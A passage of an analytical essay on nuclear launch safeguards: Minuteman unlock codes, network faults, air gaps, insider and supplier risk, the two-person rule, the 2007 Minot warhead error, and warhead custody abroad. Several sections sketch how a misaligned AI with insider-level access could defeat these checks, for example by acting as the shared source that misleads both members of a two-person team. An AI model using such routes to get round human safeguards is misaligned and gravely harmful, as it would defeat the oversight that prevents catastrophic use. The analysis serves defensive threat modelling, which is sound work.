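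Blair answered in 2015 with passages from Air Force documents. In the June 1973 revision of the Minuteman technical manual, the panel that supplied the enabling code had eight small dials, normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist required a crew member to turn a switch on that panel to "enable" but had no step for entering a code from outside.

The checklist in the March 1978 manual had a new step, in which the crew entered an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair wrote that no earlier manual in the series, going back to 1962, had mentioned unlock codes.

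The third document was SAC's official history for 1977, declassified by the time Blair quoted it. It recorded that SAC needed to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by taking the enabling code out of the center. A new panel would work only after the crew received an unlock code in the emergency action message ordering the launch.

On this evidence, Blair was right that until 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without receiving any secret from outside, which was the point that mattered for safety. The Air Force's description of codes that are not stored in the centers fits the system after the change, but SAC's history contradicts it for the years before. Blair accused the Air Force of hiding this change from Congress.

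The denial could still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for the enabling command, and the 1977 history refers to an enabling code inside the center. The equipment may have stored the real code, and the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials. Blair, however, described the zeros as the code itself. Either way, a crew could enable the missiles with one turn of a switch, so the difference matters more for the accuracy of the famous story than for the safety of the missiles.

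The evidence for SAC's motive is weaker. Neither the manuals nor the history, as Blair quoted them, records a decision to defeat a lock that McNamara had ordered, so that claim depends on Blair. His 1977 article said the centers had no such lock, but in 2004 he described one whose combination everybody knew. The two descriptions amount to the same thing in practice, but they leave it unclear what lock McNamara thought the centers had.

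The dispute shows that an unsupported assurance can last for decades. In 2014, 37 years after repairing the weakness, the Air Force was still giving Congress an account that mentioned neither the weakness nor the repair. Outsiders could check that account only because old manuals and a command history had become public.

### Moving the code out of the center

The repair came from Rivet Save, a SAC program to save money on crews. Until then, both officers had to stay awake on duty, so a launch center needed more than one crew on site to take turns. Shift patterns varied, but under one of them crews alternated between eight hours underground and eight hours above ground during a forty-hour tour. A former officer quoted in the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* remembered this schedule as physically draining. In July 1977 the Air Force moved to a single crew on a 24-hour shift.

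One crew could not stay alert for 24 hours, so SAC wanted to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch, which weakened the two-person rule. According to the 1977 history, SAC changed the equipment "to prevent unauthorized launch" while one crew member slept. Nuclear Companion, a website on Cold War history, also gives this reason. Blair claimed that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the rule, and that SAC looked for a technical fix only once it wanted to allow it.

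Blair's campaign may have contributed. In 2004 he presented the activation of the locks as a result of his warnings. But a new enabling system was already under way when his article with Brewer appeared in September 1977, and the official history attributes the change to the needs of Rivet Save. The Fletcher Committee had recommended better protection on safety grounds in 1961, and SAC finally moved the code when doing so let it employ fewer officers.

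Four officers acting together could no longer launch, because the missiles now needed an unlock code that none of them had. Visitors who seized the room, or anyone who forged an order, would also have lacked the code. This one change dealt with most of the launch risks that Blair and Brewer described, because the secret needed for a launch was no longer kept anywhere these people could reach it.

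Removing the code did nothing to stop a thief from taking a warhead, protect against a message that falsely canceled the president's codes, or make a mistaken launch less likely.

The new arrangement also somewhat weakened the squadron's veto, which depends on people in the other centers noticing a lone vote and canceling it. In *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer*, Blair (2008) described officers who disabled alarms so they could rest, and said that the officer on watch sometimes fell asleep too. A single crew would still need the unlock code, so a sleeping officer in another center matters less than before 1977. But if the code leaked, fewer people in the squadron would be awake to stop its misuse.

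Military commands held the code, although the Los Angeles Times wrote in 1988 that only the president or a successor had it. Blair wrote in 2008 that the commands spread the codes widely among commanders so that destroying a few headquarters could not prevent retaliation. The Air Force had moved the secret from hundreds of junior officers to a smaller number of command posts.

For an AI, this makes where it has access more important than how well it can deceive. Before 1977, everything needed to launch the missiles was in the launch center, so software running there would have shared a room with it. After the change, software there would lack the unlock code, and so would anyone there it could persuade. An AI with insider-level access at a command post, or in the system that generates and distributes the codes, would be past that barrier.

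The crew now receives the code only when someone sends it, so the missiles also depend on the networks that carry launch orders. In the 1990s, investigators found a serious fault in one of those networks.

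## Network faults found in American launch systems since the 1990s

A fault in a launch network can stop a valid order from reaching the weapons or let a false order through. Public discussion often uses "vulnerability" for both without distinguishing them. It focuses mostly on two episodes, one at a naval radio station in the mid-1990s and the other in a Wyoming missile squadron in 2010.

### A naval transmitter in Maine

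A Navy radio transmitter in Maine is one of the main stations that send launch orders to American missile submarines on patrol in the Atlantic. In a March 2017 New York Times article, *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, Blair wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered a gap in the station's electronic defenses that could have let outside hackers take control of it. He had heard this from unnamed military officials, and no official document cited here confirms it.

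According to Blair, the Navy was so alarmed that it "radically redesigned procedures". Submarine crews would no longer accept an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source. This seems to be the origin of the rule that a submarine surfaces to confirm such an order.

Blair did not say that anyone had used the gap, or that an intruder could also have obtained the codes. Someone who controlled only the transmitter could have blocked messages, but a false launch order would still have had to match the codes in the submarine's safe. The Navy had added an outside unlock code to its submarine missiles by 1997, so some crews in the mid-1990s may have had little more than that comparison to protect against a false order. The Navy's response suggests it did not want to rely on the comparison alone.

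Confirmation from a second source is a strong remedy because an intruder would have to control two channels at once, even if the station has other undiscovered gaps. But surfacing takes time and can reveal the submarine's position, so the Navy gave up some certainty that a valid order would go through. The rule also protects best in peacetime, since an order sent during a crisis would not be unexpected.

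### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, five launch control centers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The centers share a communication line and take turns checking the missiles' status. An Air Force spokesman quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) said one center "didn't wait to take its turn". Its signals jammed the line.

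The Air Force later traced the fault to a circuit card not properly seated in a computer at one center. Borja (2019) drew on that official analysis for a study of the land-based missile force in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*. During the outage, security staff checked the silos by camera, and inspecting all 50 sites in person took several more hours. The crews moved control of all the missiles to one center and soon brought the other centers back online, except for one that the Air Force kept offline to study.

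The Air Force found no sign of tampering and said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010). Blair wrote that the crews could not have fired them on the president's order or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them. Both statements can be true, because the Air Force also has aircraft that can launch the missiles by radio when the launch centers are out of action. An officer interviewed by The Atlantic was less calm than the officials, saying that the force could cope with perhaps five to seven missiles out of contact at a time and had never lost 50 (quoted in emptywheel's *We've Never Lost Complete Command and Control and Functionality of 50 ICBMs*, 2010). Intrusion alarms at the silos were also offline.

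The fault mainly prevented launches, but Borja pointed out that it also removed a protection. The ground centers can normally block launch commands sent from the aircraft, and during the outage they could not. If someone had imitated such a command, the crews could not have stopped it. There is no evidence that anyone tried, and an imitator would still have needed codes that the centers do not hold. The public evidence shows that a fault on one line took away the crews' veto over the whole squadron, but not that the fault could have launched a missile by itself.

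In 1998, investigators had traced similar trouble to a loose card in the same type of computer and recommended changes to how technicians installed the cards. The Air Force admitted in its 2010 analysis that it had never carried out some of these recommendations, which might have prevented or shortened the failure. In 2011, it spent more than $10 million on equipment to detect jamming on the line, new software, and hardware to hold the cards in place.

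### Red Domino and the claim of invulnerability

President Barack Obama was not satisfied with the explanation and ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses. According to Borja, this review of the land-based missiles was code-named Red Domino, and its conclusions remain classified. Blair described only one finding in detail. Unnamed officials involved in the investigation told him that the Minuteman silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' flight guidance, putting them out of action for days or weeks. That fault would also have blocked a launch.

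In 2013 Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told a Senate panel that a study of Minuteman lasting about a year had found "an invulnerable system in terms of getting into the actual command and control", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure*. It is unclear whether this study was Red Domino. Kowalski added that some supporting systems might be vulnerable and that his command had already closed those gaps. His claim of invulnerability therefore applied only to command and control, and it could be consistent with what Blair's sources said about the guidance systems.

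In March 2013, General Robert Kehler, who commanded all American nuclear forces, testified that the systems had no "significant vulnerability" that would cut the president off from the forces. But he was "very concerned" about a cyberattack and wanted a comprehensive review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Study Sees Cyber Risk for U.S. Arsenal*.

The senators were asking about *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense. The board's task force concluded that most nuclear systems had never been assessed end to end against the most capable attackers, meaning states that can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in well-protected systems, as opposed to hackers who look for existing ones. A 2007 Air Force study had examined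 part of the question, but only for land-based missiles.

The task force finished gathering information in August 2012, so it may not have seen Kowalski's study. Even if it had, a study of Minuteman could not have answered its complaint, which also covered submarines, bombers and the communications that connect them to the president. The task force also had reason to distrust confident assurances, because small Pentagon test teams using tools from the internet typically disrupted military exercises so badly that the organizers had to start again without the cyberattack. Those exercises involved conventional forces, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear ones.

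Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) again called for fuller inspection. It recommended that the commanders of U.S. Strategic Command assess the nuclear forces every year and report how confident they were that the forces would work under a major cyberattack. It also recommended a certification program that assumed the attacker had already prepared through suppliers, insiders and physical sabotage. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2018, Congress required a yearly assessment of nuclear command and control, and in the act for 2021 it required a plan to fix the problems found. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, suspected that the first results had worried Congress.

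Both task forces were mainly concerned that an attack might stop American weapons from working. That risk is different from unauthorized launch, but it can also make nuclear war more likely, because a government that doubts it will be able to fire later may decide to fire early. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) reviews this argument and notes that scholars who studied past cyber operations found little evidence that they led to escalation. Schneider thinks network structure matters more than most of this literature allows, and that centralized nodes can give a state a reason to escalate. Warren is a small example of why structure matters. The squadron had five centers so that it could survive the loss of some, but a fault on their shared line disabled them all.

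The 2013 task force also thought deterrence would hold because the few states with top-level cyber skills had a lot to lose. The threat of retaliation might not deter a misaligned AI with similar skills.

### What isolation from the internet does

Kehler's main technical reassurance was that many command systems use direct wires between two fixed points, with no connection to a wider network. Lin reported that many senior officers considered the cyber threat to the existing system fairly minimal, and he credited its wiring for this. Borja disagreed with other officers who credited the system's age. Old floppy disks can also carry malicious code, and the first ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread on them in 1989.

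An attacker who can reach only the internet cannot get into an isolated network unless a person, a device or a forgotten connection links the two. Isolation also makes it hard to copy information out or to send new instructions to malicious software inside. An AI with only network-level access would face the same obstacles, provided the network was really isolated.

Networks thought to be isolated often are not. The silo connections that Blair reported are one possible case, and Lin wrote that security specialists frequently find links between networks that their owners believe are separate. Even an isolated network has to exchange data with the outside somehow. In 2008 an infected flash drive introduced a virus to secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, and the Pentagon then banned such drives for over a year. Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges,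 also reached isolated machines. Unal and Lewis (2018) wrote in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* that an intrusion could also come through the digital equipment that technicians use to test or repair a submarine.

Isolation also does not protect against a fault that starts inside the system, such as the loose card at Warren. Nor does it protect against false information arriving through a channel the system has to use, such as a submarine's radio or the satellite links to early-warning computers.

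These faults don't prove that an outsider could cause a launch. In a report quoted by Futter, a scholar of cyber threats to nuclear weapons, a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero raised as open questions whether hackers could cross the gaps and send launch orders to the crews or the weapons, and whether an insider might help them. Blair, who worked with Global Zero, asked in 2017 whether a foreign agent could launch another country's missiles, and answered, "We don't know."

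### Suppliers and insiders

An attacker who corrupts a component before the military installs it does not need to cross an air gap. Borja warned that nuclear systems increasingly use commercial parts, which companies often design, make and assemble in different countries. A hidden feature built into a chip during manufacture is almost impossible to detect. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Air Force had not followed some of its procedures against such tampering. The programs involved included the satellites that detect missile launches and a set of terminals that carry nuclear messages.

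In tests in 2015, hardware and software flaws in those terminals also caused some emergency messages to arrive corrupted and others not to arrive at all, with no attacker involved. Known flaws take longer to fix in nuclear forces than elsewhere because the missiles are on continuous alert and maintenance needs approval from higher command.

Borja concluded that none of the weaknesses she described would by itself allow someone to retarget and launch a missile. She attributed this to layers of security and to secrecy. She thought the barriers would be much lower if someone inside the force helped, knowingly or not.

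Lin was concerned about insiders in the laboratories that maintain the warheads. The United States no longer carries out nuclear test explosions, so scientists judge the condition of aging warheads largely from computer simulations. A trusted employee could quietly alter the programs or data they rely on. Suppliers could also introduce weaknesses into the electronics that time the steps of a detonation. Most such tampering would more likely ruin a weapon than set it off. Lin thought the laboratories took the insider threat very seriously.

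He advised operators to act as if an adversary were already in their networks, and wanted people to keep enough skill to check the computers' output. The same advice applies to an AI with insider-level access. An AI that wrote or checked software for these systems would be both a supplier and an insider, and isolating the systems from the internet would do little to restrain it.

### Audits of warhead cybersecurity

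The most detailed public audits concern the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains the warheads. In *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NNSA had not fully adopted any of six basic practices for managing cyber risk in its factory equipment and building controls. The NNSA had adopted most of the six for computer systems inside weapons or in contact with them, but it had no strategy for the threats specific to those systems. Three of its seven main contractors did not think they were responsible for checking their subcontractors' security.

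GAO made nine recommendations. According to its follow-up, the NNSA had not fully carried out any of them by May 2023. That June, MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats* reported the auditors' finding that work on individual systems in weapons and factories was still in its "early stages". The NNSA produced a strategy for weapon computing in September 2023 and, in September 2024, a revised security directive requiring contractors to monitor their subcontractors. GAO now lists all nine recommendations as implemented.

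This is progress, but most of the evidence for it is new plans, directives and guidance, which do not show how well a warhead's electronics would withstand a skilled attack. The subcontractor problem is also large. GAO's *Reporting on Industrial Base Risks Needs Improvement* (2025), an audit of suppliers rather than cybersecurity, notes that contractors make or buy thousands of parts for the stockpile.

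GAO's audits of the NNSA do not cover the launch networks, which belong to the Department of Defense. The yearly assessments that Congress ordered would be the best evidence on those networks, but the public sources cited here include no findings from the assessments.

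## The two-person rule, missile submarines and the 2007 Minot error

Taking the unlock code out of the launch center made the Air Force less dependent on its crews' loyalty. But most other work on nuclear weapons has no outside code to protect it. When technicians move a warhead or service a missile, the main safeguard is that none of them works alone.

### How the rule works

The *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022) contains the U.S. Air Force's current two-person rule. Any place where one person could tamper with a weapon or a critical part is a "no-lone zone". Only a team of at least two people, authorized by the commander for that particular task, may enter one. Each member must have passed the reliability program's screening and be able to spot a wrong act, and must stop any such act at once and report it.

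The Air Force's two-person rule requires more than having a second person in the room. Staff must report a violation if someone alone had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happened. Two people who have only interim certification cannot form a team. A visitor may enter only with a two-person escort that understands the work well enough to notice something wrong. The guard at the entrance does not count as the second person for someone inside. People cleared for "Sigma 14", the Department of Energy's category for information on how someone might deliberately misuse a nuclear weapon, may not join a team with access to one.

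The two-person rule relies on the two people failing independently. If each misses a wrong act one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both will miss it one time in ten thousand. But if whatever fools the first person also fools the second, the second adds almost no protection. In 1961 the Fletcher Committee doubted that people in similar surroundings act independently. The rule is therefore much better at stopping a lone saboteur than a conspiracy or a shared mistake.

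The two-person rule also does not cover the president, who decides alone. People who worry about an irrational president are usually told that the many people between the order and the launch would refuse. Wellerstein was not reassured by senior officers' 2017 testimony to Congress, which he took to mean that the military had no formal procedure for a president who insisted.

### American submarines and the device of the 1990s

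Until the 1990s, missile submarines carried everything needed for a launch except the order, so they relied on people more than any other part of the American nuclear force. In an article for the Naval Submarine League shortly after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Navy official John Weinstein quoted two unclassified memos on the safeguards. Different officers held the various keys. A two-person team had to authenticate the launch message, as did the captain and the executive officer, who is second in command. Those two officers then had to authorize the launch to the crew, and the captain could stop it at any point.

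According to the 1986 memo, these measures prevented any individual "or group of individuals" from releasing a weapon. The list doesn't support the claim about groups, since a large enough group of the right people would have had every key. The Navy's real argument was that the group would have to be implausibly large. Admiral Holland, a former director of nuclear warfare on the Navy staff, defended this view in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* and complained that the critics trusted mechanical locks more than people. He thought adding more devices would be costly and would make selection, training and procedure seem less important.

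Jerry Miller, another contributor to the Naval Submarine League's journal, appealed to the "special trust and confidence" that the country places in its officers. He accepted that some critics were sincerely worried about a war started by mistake or by a rogue crew. But he feared that coded locks would make the Trident missile less reliable, and so less of a deterrent. The Navy's weapons also didn't face the risks that had led to locks in Europe, since a submarine at sea has no foreign pilots aboard and is hard to rob.

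The government eventually overruled this position. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney set up an advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to review the safeguards against unauthorized use. Much of its 1992 report remains classified, but *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, describes what became public. The committee considered coded devices for weapons at sea, and the Pentagon finished adding them to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. A submarine crew now needs a code from outside to launch, as Minuteman crews have since 1977. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch, but little is public about what came of that.

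The lock probably hindered the Navy less than its officers feared because, as Wiesner had pointed out in 1962, a code can be sent wherever an order can. The lock prevents a launch only when the crew would have fired without an order, which the Navy had already ruled out in its 1984 memo with the words "under no circumstances".

### Why British crews need no outside code

Britain allows a launch without a fresh order, which is the main reason its submarines have no such lock. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explained the reasoning in *United Kingdom*, using only public information. Britain is small enough that one overwhelming strike could destroy both the government and the means of sending an order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the captain of each missile submarine, with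 instructions for that case. A coded lock that only London could open would make the letter useless, so each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch.

The prime minister can still order a launch in the ordinary way, and two operators then handle the message at every stage. Aboard the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic material. The missiles have had no targets loaded since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire, which gives people time to question a strange order.

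| | American submarines | British submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the order aboard | A two-person team, then the captain and executive officer | Two officers other than the captain |
| Code needed from outside | Yes, since 1996 or 1997 | No |
| Launch if the government is destroyed | Only on an order from the president or a successor | Possible under the prime minister's letter |

In November 2007, the BBC caused a public controversy by reporting that a British submarine commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. The defence ministry stood by its safeguards, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The BBC's Newsnight program also found that the Royal Navy had once responded to a proposal for coded locks by saying it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy their orders, according to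 the World Socialist Web Site (2007). The program also reported the official view that crews are trained to spot a rogue commander.

The weak point of the British arrangement is that the captain must judge whether Britain has been destroyed. An Arms Control Wonk post (2007), drawing on the historian Peter Hennessy, noted that the captain can listen for any broadcast but cannot radio out to ask. Gower wrote that the captain must complete a long and exhaustive process before opening the letter, but the details are secret.

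A comment below Gower's essay is the best evidence on whether officers might defy orders. Robert Forsyth, former second in command of a Polaris missile submarine, wrote that he and the other senior officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive indications that Britain was under attack, because they did not want to start a nuclear war. Gower was appalled and called this insubordination that had left a gaping hole in British and NATO security.

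The two senior officers aboard had privately agreed to hold fire, against what Gower considered their explicit orders. Their pact made an unauthorized launch no more likely, but screening and mutual observation evidently did not reveal it at the time, and Gower appears to have learned of it only decades later. A pact to launch would need many more people and be much harder to hide.

### Six warheads on the wrong wing

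Conspiracies are rare, and it is much more common for several people to share a mistake. In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Technicians at Minot removed the warheads, and B-52 bombers flew the missiles south, each carrying six under each wing on a rack called a pylon.

The fullest public account is the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a task force under Larry Welch, a retired general who had led the Air Force. Staff had chosen two pylons for the flight on 30 August, but later replaced one with a pylon whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews worked from each day. Those documents still listed the original pair, one of which still had its nuclear warheads.

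Four groups were supposed to check what the missiles carried:

- The crew that opened the storage building should have verified every missile before doing anything else, which takes about 45 minutes. It did not do this properly, and the towing crew was already hooking up the trailer in the meantime.
- The towing crew did not inspect the missiles.
- The crew chief at the aircraft accepted the load without the required check.
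- The B-52's navigator checked the pylon under the right wing, which was harmless, but not the one under the left, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*.

DVIDS, a military news service, also reported that Minot's control center did not look up the pylon's status in its database.

The bomber flew more than 1,400 miles with six nuclear warheads that nobody aboard knew about, each about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The warheads sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours until a towing crew followed the procedure and found them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that nobody had missed the warheads for over 36 hours.

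The Minot error happened even though whole crews, rather than lone individuals, handled the missiles. The crews apparently all believed the missiles were empty because of the same outdated document. If the four checks had been independent, one careful crew would have been enough to catch the error.

The task force found that the checks had been getting weaker for years. Crews had once marked harmless pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones. By 2007, crews at Minot used a single sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to verify serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons when it took them over, though it kept this practice for land-based missile warheads. The checklists told some crews to "verify" the payload, but not everyone understood that this meant they had to look at it.

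Official inquiries disagreed about how far the problem went. The Air Force's first investigation blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. Welch's task force blamed declining attention to nuclear work across most of the Defense Department since the Cold War. B-52 and weapons crews told the task force they typically spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. The wider explanation fits better, because interviews with other crews found the same confusion about the rules. Inspectors had also missed the shortcuts, and some of their exercises involved preparing only one aircraft.

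The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily withdrew the nuclear certification of 90 people. The three inquiries produced 132 recommendations, and by February 2008 the Air Force had carried out nearly a quarter of them. The task force wanted the Air Force to bring back the signed handovers with serial numbers and to stop storing nuclear missiles alongside harmless ones.

In 2006, the year before the Minot error, the Air Force mistakenly shipped parts of land-based nuclear missiles to Taiwan. After both incidents, Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which wrote that the investigations had revealed "a serious erosion of focus, expertise, mission readiness, resources, and discipline". Three and a half years after the Minot flight, another review found progress but also serious remaining issues, according to Hans Kristensen's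 *Defense Science Board*. The review recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units.

None of this brought anyone close to using a weapon. General Daniel Darnell told the Senate that the warheads had been secure and in the hands of American airmen throughout. Airmen did guard and fly the aircraft, but they did not know it carried nuclear weapons, so they did not protect them as nuclear weapons.

### The cheating scandal and the incident list

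In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test, some by texting answers to one another. It suspended 34 officers at first, and the number under suspicion later passed 90. Some had known about the cheating but not reported it.

The two-person rule needs each officer to be competent enough to spot a partner's wrong act and honest enough to report it. At Malmstrom, officers failed the honesty requirement by covering for one another on a test of their competence. Cheating on a test is very different from launching a missile, though, and an officer who copied an answer may well have known the job.

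In 2015, Blair cited a list, obtained through a freedom of information request, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. The Air Force calls this category "Dull Sword". The incidents ranged from broken handling equipment to security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional.

The total is hard to interpret because it mixes worn-out parts with deliberate misconduct, and because a unit that reports every small fault will look worse than one that hides them. It does show that the Air Force's reporting system was catching problems after Minot. The intentional violations matter most for the two-person rule, because it assumes that the second person will object.

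### Two people who trust the same screen

The two-person rule is a strong safeguard against an AI with only network-level access, because the AI would need at least two people to move a warhead or turn a key for it. If it bribed or deceived one technician, the partner could still notice. An American submarine crew would also need a code from outside the submarine, however many of its members the AI had won over.

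The two-person rule gives much weaker protection when both people get their information from the same place. Two officers can check a launch message against codes from a sealed safe because the codes reached them by a different route. But if two technicians follow the same digital work order and it is wrong, they will probably both be wrong. This happened at Minot with an outdated list, though no one intended harm. An AI with insider-level access that kept maintenance schedules or answered crews' questions about procedure would be the common source for everyone, including people on different teams who never met.

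The Barksdale crew caught the mistake by looking at the missiles. To guard against an AI in the same way, someone would have to examine the weapon itself and compare its serial number with a record made independently of the AI. The signed handovers that the Air Force had dropped would do this, provided the signers did not simply confirm what a screen displayed.

Reliance on an AI adviser could also weaken the skill that the two-person rule requires. A technician who always asks the software for the next step may lose the ability to tell when that step is wrong. The partner would have the same problem, even if both followed every rule.

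Someone might eventually propose software as the second person, since it does not get tired or fall asleep. The Air Force rule requires two individuals who have passed the reliability program, and that program's medical evaluations and interviews would reveal little about an AI. Pairing two copies of the same model would be worse than pairing two people, since the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

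An AI would have no outside code to steal on a British submarine, and the main safeguard would be the crew's judgment. A forged order would still have to satisfy two officers with separate cryptographic material. The decision to open the prime minister's letter depends more on what the submarine can hear, so the strength of that safeguard depends on how many unrelated signs of destruction the captain must find first.

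## Warheads kept apart from launch crews: Soviet custody, China and Ukraine

Separate custody keeps the warheads, or the codes for them, away from the launch crews, which is the opposite of the British submarine arrangement. In its strictest form, someone has to drive the warhead to the missile before anyone can fire it.

*The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) describes the advantages and drawbacks of storing warheads away from missiles. Separation protects against a crew acting without orders, gives leaders time to find out that they have misread an enemy, and keeps the warhead away from missile fuel that might burn. But it also slows the response to a genuine order. In the Cold War both superpowers feared losing their weapons before they could use them, so they kept large parts of their strategic forces ready to fire within minutes. Depots are also tempting targets,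 and an enemy who saw trucks carrying warheads to missiles in a crisis might take it as preparation for an attack.

### The Soviet warhead custodians

The Soviet Union started with separate custody partly because the weapons industry stored its first bombs as components that only specialized crews could put together. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the military took over this work in 1958. The defense ministry gave it to a new branch, the 12th Main Directorate, which still holds Russian warheads today.

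Early Soviet ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads, and Soviet bombers apparently never flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard. If an order came, the directorate's troops would take warheads out of storage, move them to an agreed point and mount them. Units checked a code in the order against one the General Staff had sent them in advance. Naval weapons were an exception, since ships' crews took custody of them once they were loaded. The weapons had no coded locks, so most of the protection came from keeping warheads away from launchers and from needing two organizations to bring them together.

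This changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos, ready to fire. The directorate's troops installed the warhead and then handed the armed missile to its crew. Coded locks came much later than the first weapons, so for some years the crews seem to have had armed missiles with neither separate custody nor such locks.

Soviet designers then moved the barrier against unauthorized launch from the warhead depot to the command network. In peacetime the missiles cannot carry out a launch order. The leadership must first send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opens the channels that a launch order would use. This command does not order a launch, and Podvig thinks leaders might send it fairly readily in an emergency. The designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The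 Fletcher Committee had already told American engineers that such small probability estimates have very little meaning.

Three officials have terminals for giving permission: the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. According to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the code has to come from at least two of them. De Andreis and Calogero thought the chief of the General Staff might have had all three terminals within reach for a day or two during the attempted coup of August 1991. They also noted that the top leadership could fire land-based missiles without going through the crews, in which case the codes would be nearly the only safeguard.

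Russia kept separate custody of the weapons it did not need ready within minutes. In the mid-1990s most of its long-range missiles had warheads mounted, while the directorate stored many of its other warheads.

### China's loaded silos

China relied on separation for longer. For decades, outside analysts have understood that it kept most of its warheads in central storage, off its missiles, in peacetime. This suited its declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, because a country that plans only to retaliate can wait hours for its warheads, provided enough of them survive. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), published by a research center at the Livermore laboratory, traces the no-first-use policy to Mao Zedong, who saw the bomb as protection against "nuclear blackmail" and not as a weapon for fighting wars.

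Recent evidence suggests that China no longer wants to wait. In 2021 independent analysts, including the Federation of American Scientists, revealed three new fields with silos for up to 320 solid-fuel missiles. The Federation reports that the Pentagon has since raised its estimate of how many of these silos hold missiles, from "at least some" in its 2024 report on China's military to probably more than 100 in its December 2025 report.

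The 2025 report also describes what the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike" capability, in which China would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attacking warheads explode. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the report, China can detect a launch within 90 seconds and issue an alert within three to four minutes. In a December 2024 test, China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

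The figure of 100 counts missiles in silos, whether or not they carry warheads. But crews could not bring warheads from a distant depot in the few minutes between a warning and an impact, so the posture the Pentagon describes makes sense only if some of those missiles already carry them. SIPRI, which makes its own estimates, judged in 2024 that China might have begun keeping a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

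The Chinese government says its policy has not changed. Its recent white paper on arms control, quoted by the Miami Herald, says only that China is improving its "strategic early warning", command and control, and "rapid response". The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. The Livermore paper found that the no-first-use policy had continued while interest in early warning counterstrike had grown. The two are compatible because a launch on warning is meant as retaliation, although China would be striking first by mistake if it launched on a false warning.

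China has probably started to give up separate custody of warheads for part of its force, but public evidence does not show how large a part. For those missiles, protection would have to come from codes, crews and accurate warning, and there is little public information about how good China's are.

India and Pakistan are also generally thought to have kept warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. India is under similar pressure to end this practice. It has put nuclear missiles on submarines, which cannot return to a depot to collect warheads in a crisis, and SIPRI noted in 2025 that its newer land-based missiles, which travel in sealed canisters, might carry warheads in peacetime. Pakistan has developed short-range weapons for use against an invading army, and a commander would probably want those armed early.

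### Ukraine's inheritance

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. This is the closest recorded case to a test of whether locks and codes can stop a capable state from using nuclear weapons it already has. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, drew on archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States. She counted 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 tactical weapons.

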